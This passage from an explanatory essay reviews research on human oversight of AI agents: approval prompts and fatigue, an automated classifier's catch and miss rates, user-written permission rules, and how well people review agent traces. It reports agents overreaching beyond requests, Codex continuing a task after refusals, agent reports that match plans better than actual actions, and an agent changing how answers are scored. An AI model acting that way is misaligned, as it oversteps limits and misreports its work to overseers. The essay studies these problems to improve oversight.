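Matsnev asked the model to rate both its confidence in the next action and how incomplete the user's request seemed. An agent might have low confidence because the task is hard or because the user left something out, and asking the user is likely to help only in the second case. The agent had to ask for clarification if the request scored 0.5 or more for incompleteness on a scale from 0 to 1.

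He tested five language models on shopping and household tasks after removing details from half of the requests. He scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unclear requests that the agent asked about with the share of its questions that concerned unclear requests. Replacing a single confidence number with the two-number method raised the average F1 from 0.18 to 0.46 in shopping and from 0.39 to 0.68 in household tasks.

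These scores are still low. Because half of the requests were unclear, an agent that asked every time would have scored 0.67. The new method scored lower than that in shopping and about the same in household tasks. Results varied widely between models. In shopping, GLM-4.7 scored 0.76, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.15 and asked for clarification on only a tenth of the unclear requests. The extra instructions may also have distracted the agents, since their average success rate across all the tests fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. The researchers made requests unclear by deleting words, but real users leave things out less systematically.

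The method would probably not have helped the family, whose request was already clear. Models also tend to be overconfident, so they underestimate p. If the payment agent estimates p at 1% when it is really 8%, the apparent saving from asking the attentive parent falls from $8.64 to $1.08, and the agent buys the tickets without asking.

### Predicting when a user will step in

A system can try to learn from the moments when people intervene, rather than estimate p. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people using the CowPilot browser extension. Each person did ten set tasks and ten of their own choosing, producing 400 runs and more than 4,200 actions in total. People stepped in to fix mistakes or free a stuck agent, to express preferences they hadn't mentioned, and to handle parts of websites that the agent couldn't operate.

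The researchers grouped the participants by how often they intervened, how many steps they did themselves and when, and whether they gave control back.

| Pattern | When people stepped in | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | Let the agent finish |
| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late in the task | Alternated with the agent |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier in the task | Returned control to the agent |
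| Takeover | Rarely, and usually late | Tended to finish the task themselves |

The four groups are a useful description of these participants, but 20 people are too few to show that users in general fall into four types. The researchers also set the grouping software to find four groups.

Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict, before each action, whether the user would intervene, leaving out the hands-off group, who never did. In the test data, users intervened at about one step in seven, so always predicting "no" was right 85.3% of the time while missing every intervention. The best trained model had the same accuracy. Its F1 score for interventions was 0.30, compared with 0.26 for predicting one at every step. Guo and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 61 to 63 percentage points, but the untrained models they started from did far worse than always predicting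 "no".

In a follow-up with 16 people, the agent asked for help only when a trained model predicted that the user would intervene. Users' ratings averaged 36.8% higher than earlier ratings of the original extension. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two versions, and 12 of the 16 had never used the original. The ratings included effort, speed and the feeling of control, but they don't show whether people caught more errors.

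A model that predicts when people will intervene can also miss cases where they should. If parents usually overlook a wrong date, a model trained on their behaviour will predict that they won't intervene, so the agent won't ask about the date.

### When the reviewer gets tired

Escalating more actions can reduce the attention each one gets. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more work than people can properly review and people approve it by reflex. In the simple rule, c therefore falls as the questions accumulate.

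Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with a guard, a program that gives each proposed action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity, C. After that, their catch rate falls by two percentage points with each escalation until it reaches 20%. After n escalations, it is

c(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

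Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. He had labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking, and the simulation counts these as dangerous.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
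|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A guard that escalates too little lets dangerous actions through, but one that escalates too much tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous actions too. The safest setting is between these extremes, though in this simulation it still sends most actions to a person.

We can apply the same curve to the museum tickets. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the payment question is worth its $2 cost until about the 65th escalation, when the catch rate has fallen to 20% and the expected saving to $1.92.

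Each question also makes later ones less effective, which the simple rule leaves out. Suppose the reviewer is already past their capacity and ten more decisions like the ticket purchase are coming. One extra question lowers the catch rate on each of them by two percentage points, which costs 10 × 0.02 × $9.60 = $1.92 in total. This nearly doubles the cost of the question, so a product that interrupts people about harmless actions may be causing them to miss errors elsewhere.

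The finding that more escalation can reduce safety comes only from a simulation, with no human reviewers. Turan says the result follows from the fatigue curve he assumed. If the reviewer never tired, escalating everything would be the safest policy in the same simulation. The curve also leaves out any recovery after a break.

The percentages are even less certain than the general pattern. Turan chose difficult cases, and two-thirds of them counted as dangerous, whereas a working agent may propose mostly routine actions. The labels were also one person's judgement. When three language models playing different kinds of reviewer labelled the same actions, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. A product team would need to measure its own reviewers' catch rates before using the model to decide how much to escalate.

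## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

Turan's simulated reviewer at first catches every dangerous action. When Anthropic tested real people in 2026, they caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue seems to have made them worse, but they let most of the dangerous commands through even when fresh.

### What triggers a prompt and what it shows

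Products decide which actions need approval mainly by the type of action. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent in Claude Code's manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, but it reads files in the project's folder without asking. In looser modes, it doesn't ask about file edits, actions that pass an automated check, or almost anything.

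An approval prompt for a shell command usually shows the command but not its effect. If the command runs a script, the user sees the script's name but not what the script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links this problem to 31 of 290 reports of damaged files. The user can allow the action once, refuse it, or in many cases tell the agent not to ask again. According to Anthropic, users can also attach a comment to their answer on most Claude Code prompts.

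Agents that work with websites and personal accounts vary more. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve these actions in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even under a setting called "Needs approval". A user who chose that setting could reasonably have believed they were approving everything. These products change often, so the details may be out of date.

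### How "always allow" adds up

In Claude Code, a "don't ask again" approval for file edits lasts until the session ends. For a shell command, it is permanent within the project folder, according to Anthropic's documentation. A rule saved from a prompt covers only what appeared in the prompt, but many users write broader rules themselves.

A rule that allows any command beginning with "python" is broader than it sounds. Python is a general-purpose programming language, so an agent with that permission can delete files or send data elsewhere without another prompt. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for whole languages such as Python. It also found that 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command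 or used the mode that skips permission checks, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

Permissions are easier to add than to take back. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent products and found approval prompts in 15 of them. They argue that "always allow" clicks steadily widen what an agent may do, and that no product has a principled way to narrow it again. Michael and Roesner found an extreme case in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. After giving it access to a folder, they could not withdraw that access within the app, and old sessions still had it when reopened. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 permission systems designed by researchers, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

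### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's response. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

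The researchers gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second language model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic reports the totals below and the figures for the two kinds of disagreement. The other figures are calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
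| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Asking about the museum payment becomes worthwhile at a catch rate of about 21%, which is higher than the testers' rate.

Under these conditions, people also added little to the automated check. Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, testers refused six, or about 5%. Blocking a command whenever either the classifier or the tester objected would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 with the classifier alone.

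The decline from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but some of it could come from differences between testers. Someone who approves everything quickly will reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than someone who reads each one, so the testers who saw the dangerous prompt late may have been more careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether the researchers randomised how many prompts came before the dangerous one. Auto mode's rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

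### Would people do better on their own work?

The testers had no files of their own to lose, and many may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen in a test environment. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete a month of work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and they hadn't spent months answering the same prompts on the same project. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the 13.6% is good evidence that a prompt can fail badly, but not an estimate of how often developers miss dangerous commands at work.

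The test also counts only misses, so a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Anthropic found in an earlier evaluation that auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. There is no matching figure for how often the testers refused safe commands.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The change also makes the product more useful to customers because the agent can work longer without stopping. These incentives don't make the numbers wrong, and a gap of 75 percentage points is too large to come from small choices in the analysis. But Anthropic's researchers decided what counted as a clearly dangerous command, and people might do better, or the classifier worse, on commands whose danger depends on the project.

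The usage data are weaker evidence. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that many do so by reflex, but it also says that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If two in every hundred prompts deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show whether users read the prompts.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which shows that they engage with the plans. But they may reject a good plan because they prefer a different approach, and in the experiment by He and colleagues, people were poor at telling flawed plans from correct ones. The rejection rate is therefore not evidence that people are better at catching danger in a plan than in a command.

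Anthropic also compared real sessions that used manual approval with ones that used auto mode, from May and June 2026. All came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged them for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity ran from 0, for something like overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Of these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

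Unlike the test with hired testers, this comparison covers real work, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode. People who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on riskier systems. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the harmful share would be lower even if auto mode prevented no harm.

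### How developers say they decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approving something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

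About 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 82% were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment. Sixty-two percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never let it act as the system's administrator.

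Selective reading makes sense if people recognise the requests that need attention. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a command chosen to be clearly dangerous, so Salerno and colleagues' respondents either are more careful than those testers or overestimate how well selective reading works. We can't tell which from the survey, because it recorded what people say they do, and its volunteers may have had unusually strong views about permissions.

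Wu and colleagues found in a survey that 64% of developers often approve at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

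Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who are deeply involved with agents probably both hear about more problems and approve more actions without close review, in ways the adjustment did not capture. This is more likely than hearing about problems making people careless. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that warnings alone will fix careless approval.

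Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, rather than checking the remaining prompts more carefully. Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, less often approved four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands. Diffs may help by giving the reader something definite to check, but people who read them may also be more careful in general.

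Even a correct refusal may not stop an agent from doing what the user refused. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after which it stopped asking but continued the task. The interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. A user who only clicks a button to refuse can't indicate whether they mean "not this command" or "don't do this at all", but they could explain in a comment attached to the refusal.

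### When users write the rules

If people are inattentive in the middle of a task, they might do better by deciding in advance which actions to allow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach; they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

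One group approved or refused every action. A second group reviewed only the ten actions that a language model had selected beforehand, and the other eight ran automatically. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five actions fit none of these categories and ran automatically for this group.

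| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent on permissions | Overreach approved when the person was asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 40% |
| Automated review first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 46% |
| User-written rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules | 67% |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action. They also blocked about 15 points less than those with the automated design, but that difference was not statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

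The main reason is that most of the rules left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When asked, they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. In the private-information category, "never" would have blocked all the overreach without stopping any necessary action, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. They couldn't have known this when they wrote their rules, so keeping the decision open was understandable.

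It is unclear why they then approved more than the other groups. Setting rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this. Those who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so the people who answered those prompts were the more permissive ones. This can't fully explain the difference, because the group's overall blocking rate, which includes the "never" rules, was also the lowest.

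The results from the automated design are also discouraging, because good screening doesn't help much if people then approve the actions. The model sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, who still approved 46%.

Overreaching actions aren't necessarily dangerous. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. The session took about 11 minutes, and nobody's money or messages were at risk. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended. The original randomised sample gave a similar result but had only 16 people in that group.

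### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to show fewer prompts. Anthropic's testers caught more dangerous commands early in a session than late, which supports this, but even early on they missed about five in six. In Yan's experiment, cutting the prompts from 18 to ten did not raise the share of overreach that people blocked, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anybody. Nobody has yet tested whether months with rare prompts would restore attention. As for which prompts to keep, 65% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

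A second approach is for the prompt to state what the action will do and whether it can be reversed. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether and how an action can be rolled back, with stronger warnings when it can't. For the museum tickets, "Allow payment of $120?" would become "Buy nonrefundable tickets for Saturday the 14th?" This would address the complaint that people can't judge a command they don't understand, but the recommendation is based on interviews and survey answers, not on a test of such prompts.

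There is a hint that clearer prompts help. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions of each action, including the amount, recipient or data involved, and those asked to approve every action refused about 60% of the overreach. Anthropic's testers refused 14% of the dangerous commands. But the two studies differ in almost every other way. In particular, seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers had to notice a single bad command among many ordinary ones. An experiment that showed the same dangerous commands with and without a statement of their effects would be more informative than either study. A clearer prompt would still fail if it only repeated the search agent's date.

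Approving a whole plan replaces many small decisions with one that people seem to take more seriously, judging by the 39% rejection rate. But a plan can't show actions that the agent adds later, and neither the usage data nor He and colleagues' experiment shows that approving plans prevents harmful actions.

A standing rule enforced by ordinary software, such as a ban on deletion, works as well on the five-hundredth action as on the first. But it is hard to get people to write rules that are both firm and suitable. Of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, 12 tried to reduce the effort asked of users, 11 defined their rules with formal precision, and 12 enforced them without relying on an AI model's judgement, but none fully achieved all three.

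Rules written in everyday language also have to be matched to an agent's tools. Yan built a classifier to do this and used it to simulate "never" rules. It failed to block 14% of the tools a rule should have blocked, and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced missed blocks to 11%, but raised interference with allowed tools to 7%, in the form of unnecessary prompts.

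Yan suggests that a product could learn from repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one particular person. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or deadlines rather than a preference. These views are compatible if the product asks the user to confirm the rule and makes it easy to remove. If it created rules without asking, approvals given with little attention would become permanent permissions.

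Automated review has the strongest evidence of the five, though nearly all of it comes from Anthropic, which sells it. Auto mode allows file reads, edits inside the project and actions covered by narrow user rules without review. It ignores broad rules, such as those allowing all Python commands. A classifier reviews all other actions in two stages. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the first stage, a quick yes-or-no filter, wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. The second stage reasons about the actions the first has flagged. Adding it cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

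The sample had only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier. Yan also cites independent testing in which automated permission checks missed some actions that went beyond deliberately ambiguous requests.

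When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. The prompts that follow may be the ones most worth reading, because the agent has repeatedly tried something risky. Nobody seems to have measured whether people read them more carefully.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepted in August 2026 that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and said he wanted to find productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. That approach depends less on anyone's judgement at the moment of action, but it limits what the agent can do.

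For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems an organisation depends on, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves rather than use auto mode. Its earlier account called auto mode "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully approves every action by hand. The study with 1,053 testers doesn't contradict this, because it measured what people do when prompts interrupt their work, not what an expert does when asked to examine one important change. But the advice helps only if the review is a deliberate examination of that sort, and a standard approval prompt does little to produce one.

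A check built like auto mode might not have saved the family's $120 either. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the contents of the web pages the agent has read, and the mistake is on one of those pages. The family asked for museum tickets and the agent is buying museum tickets, so the purchase looks authorised.

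## Can people find errors by reviewing what an agent did?

If no approval prompt or classifier stops the museum purchase, the family can still discover the wrong date by reviewing what the agents did. To edit the plan, refuse the payment or take over, someone must first notice that something is wrong. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set controls in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. Reviewing suits people who delegate a task to free themselves for something else. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, eight of 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running and come back to check.

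### What a trace contains

To let people review an agent's work, products show a trace, the record of the agent's plan, actions and reasons. In Magentic-UI, the trace starts with the request and the plan. Under each planned step, it lists the agent's actions and the reasons for them, and the user can collapse a group of actions into a short summary. A second panel holds screenshots, and an icon beside an action opens the matching one. A final summary gives the answer. Some products also add citations that link a statement to its source.

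The agent writes the plan and the final report, but the software around it logs its actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the plans, reports and logs from thousands of real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, while the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Any report has to omit most actions, many of which don't matter to the reader. More worryingly, when agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than what they had done. The measure is coarse, since it sorts all actions into six broad types, but the result suggests that reports are least informative about the work when the agent has improvised.

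The full log has the opposite problem of including too much. For *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), two researchers labelled every step in 96 runs by web agents. An average run had about 12 steps, only three of which contained anything a person would need to verify the answer. The others included page loading, failed clicks and abandoned searches.

Newer designs are meant to make the log easier to navigate. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a diagram. The user can open the steps that produced errors and start a new branch of the run with different instructions. This approach works for failures the software can detect, such as an invalid command. The museum search would show no error because the page loaded and the agent found a slot.

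### Three studies with 12 people each

In February 2026, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published three studies of how well people review Magentic-UI's work. All the participants worked for a large technology company and were somewhat familiar with agents, so they may have been better prepared than the museum family.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could change the plan, step in or try again. The person and the agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family with two adults and two young children would save over four aquarium visits by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets.

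In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, one because Magentic-UI mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

These counts combine the agent's mistakes with people's failure to fix them, so they don't show what share of errors people missed. The second study tested reviewing alone, by having participants look at finished runs and judge whether the answer was right. They used three designs the researchers had made by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation design gave a short written justification with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions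 the agent had made. The full trace was always available.

| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

People did best with the specification, but they also took longest and went back to the full trace more often. Each design had its own three questions, which may explain some of the difference.

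For the third study, the researchers linked a specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it led to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the ordinary trace for four and the new interface for the other four.

The study reports its results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. The result is then corrected slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate the effect. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For example, when participants missed an error, their confidence averaged 3.64 out of 7 with the ordinary trace and 4.82 with the new interface. Dividing the difference of 1.18 by the standard deviation of about 1.34 gives 0.88, or 0.85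 after the correction.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy on all answers | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 out of 7 | 4.82 out of 7 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

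The confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For accuracy, it runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the new interface may still help. The interval for time includes zero. The interval for participants' confidence only just excludes zero, which could have happened by chance because the study made several comparisons. A study of twelve people can reveal a problem worth testing on a larger group, but it can't measure precisely how big the problem is.

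The number of errors people caught can also be worked out from the averages for confidence. People recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and the same number with the new interface, though they found errors faster with the new interface. The whole gain in accuracy came from two right answers that people had rejected when using the ordinary trace.

### Why people miss errors in plain view

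In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," one wrote. But an agent can choose the right website, search it methodically and still misread a date. The flowchart shows the process at a level where it looks sensible even when the answer is wrong, which may be why people caught the fewest errors with it. Without the process, though, some participants couldn't make sense of the specification because they didn't know what the agent had done.

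Evidence could also reassure people even when they didn't examine it. Some participants didn't open all the screenshots when several supported one point. Others checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. Several practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues skipped the agent's displayed reasoning or gave up on it because there was too much.

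People's idea of a correct answer also changed as they watched. Some added items to their food order after seeing the menu. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably enough. An agent that meets every requirement written at the start may therefore still produce something the user no longer wants.

In a larger study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a flaw that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, yet they fixed only 28 of the 71 flaws. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the flaw, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

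In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond running the required tests. But in 23 cases the checks were generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases people examined a risk relevant to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the flaw. Five times, they had that evidence on the screen and didn't recognise what it meant.

One task was to calculate a customer's balance, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, a parent could confirm that $120 is the right price for the tickets and that the family is free on Saturday, but still not check the date on the museum's page.

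People fixed 28% of the flaws in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after getting feedback on how well their earlier solutions had done. They made extra checks about equally often in both halves, but the later checks more often led them to recognise the flaw. Practice with the tasks, rather than the feedback, may explain some of the improvement.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden flaws when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a trouble-free task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

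### Do explanations make people better judges?

These results were partly foreseeable from earlier research on AI explanations. As Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note, many studies found that explaining an AI system's behaviour often doesn't help people accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. An explanation can make an answer more convincing even when the answer is wrong.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (Hedges' g = −0.23). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as doing worse than either alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated review of 420 papers, found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53).

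The two findings are compatible because help from an AI system can improve a person's decisions even if the person still accepts some of its mistakes and overrules some of its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI led to performance gains when people were better at the task and losses when the AI was better. Neither average isolates the effect of explanations or traces, but the pattern suggests that if an agent is right more often than its reviewer, asking the reviewer for a general verdict could make the results worse. Asking about something only the reviewer knows, such as which Saturday the family meant, is less likely to do so.

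Another approach is to make people think about the task before they see the AI's work. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell et al., 2026) tested this in an essay-writing experiment with 398 people. One group could ask the AI to write text only after stating a position and an argument for it. Another group got the same access after a similar delay, regardless of what they had written. Everybody then looked for errors in AI-written passages on the same topic. As with the linked specification, the clearer benefit was speed, since the group that had to develop an argument finished faster but spotted errors with comparable accuracy.

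### Interfaces that made a difference

At least one experiment did find that interactive explanations improved error detection. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 students worked solutions to school maths problems. One group saw plain text, and the other three saw interactive versions with the solution shown as highlighted steps, lines of simple code or a graph. Accuracy was 73.5% with plain text and between 80.6% and 85.6% with the interactive versions. Students using the graph found the faulty step 85.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% for plain text.

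The accuracy figures need careful interpretation because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. Someone who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. The faulty step is harder to guess, so the students' success at finding it is better evidence that the layout helped. But everything the students needed was on the screen, whereas a person reviewing a web agent may also have to check what the agent didn't look at.

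A graph worked best here, while a flowchart did worst in the Magentic-UI study, possibly because they showed different information. The maths graph showed the value at each point and the operation that produced it, so a student could recalculate any step. The flowchart mainly showed which actions the agent had taken. A reviewer could agree with every action without learning whether the agent had carried it out correctly.

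HANSEL, a system by Zhang and colleagues, shows reviewers the live pages behind an agent's answer, with the agent's filters and searches restored and the relevant parts highlighted. In one example, the agent had looked for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit. A user who spots the wrong location can change it on the page and see the right results.

The researchers tested HANSEL with 14 people, comparing it with an ordinary interface that had source links and a step-by-step trace. On tasks they completed correctly, participants took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. When the agent's answer was wrong, they submitted the right one in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Overall accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 without it.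 As with Magentic-UI, people worked faster and felt surer without clearly catching more errors.

Another model can also search the record and show people only what needs their judgement. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that groups the evidence in an agent's record so that a monitoring model can pick out important decisions the user may not know about. For example, a coding agent might change how a program scores answers, which alters what the score means. With the tool, most of the eight models tested became better at identifying such decisions and locating the evidence. The experiments measured the models' performance, so they don't show whether people reading the results would catch more errors.

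Failed runs often contain evidence that such a monitor could find. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72% of the failed runs in its sample contained information contradicting the error before the run failed, and that no agent acted on it in 88% of those cases. The museum purchase is a failure of this kind, since the page that the search agent misread shows the correct date.

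### Two traces of the museum purchase

Suppose this Saturday is the 14th and the slot on the museum's page is for the 21st. The same work could produce either of these traces just before the payment:

| Step | Trace that hides the error | Trace that makes the date checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Found a free slot on Saturday at 11:00 on the museum's website | Required date: Saturday the 14th. Date on the museum's page: Saturday the 21st, with a picture of that part of the page |
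| Calendar | Confirmed that the family is free on Saturday | Date checked in the calendar: Saturday the 14th |
| Payment | Ready to buy tickets for Saturday, $120 | Ready to pay $120. Assumption: nonrefundable tickets are acceptable |

Every line of the vaguer trace sounds right. The agents used the official website, checked the calendar and kept to the day the family asked for. "Saturday" fits both dates, so the parent would have to open the screenshot to find the mistake, but nothing in the trace gives them a reason to open it. With the other trace, they only have to compare two dates.

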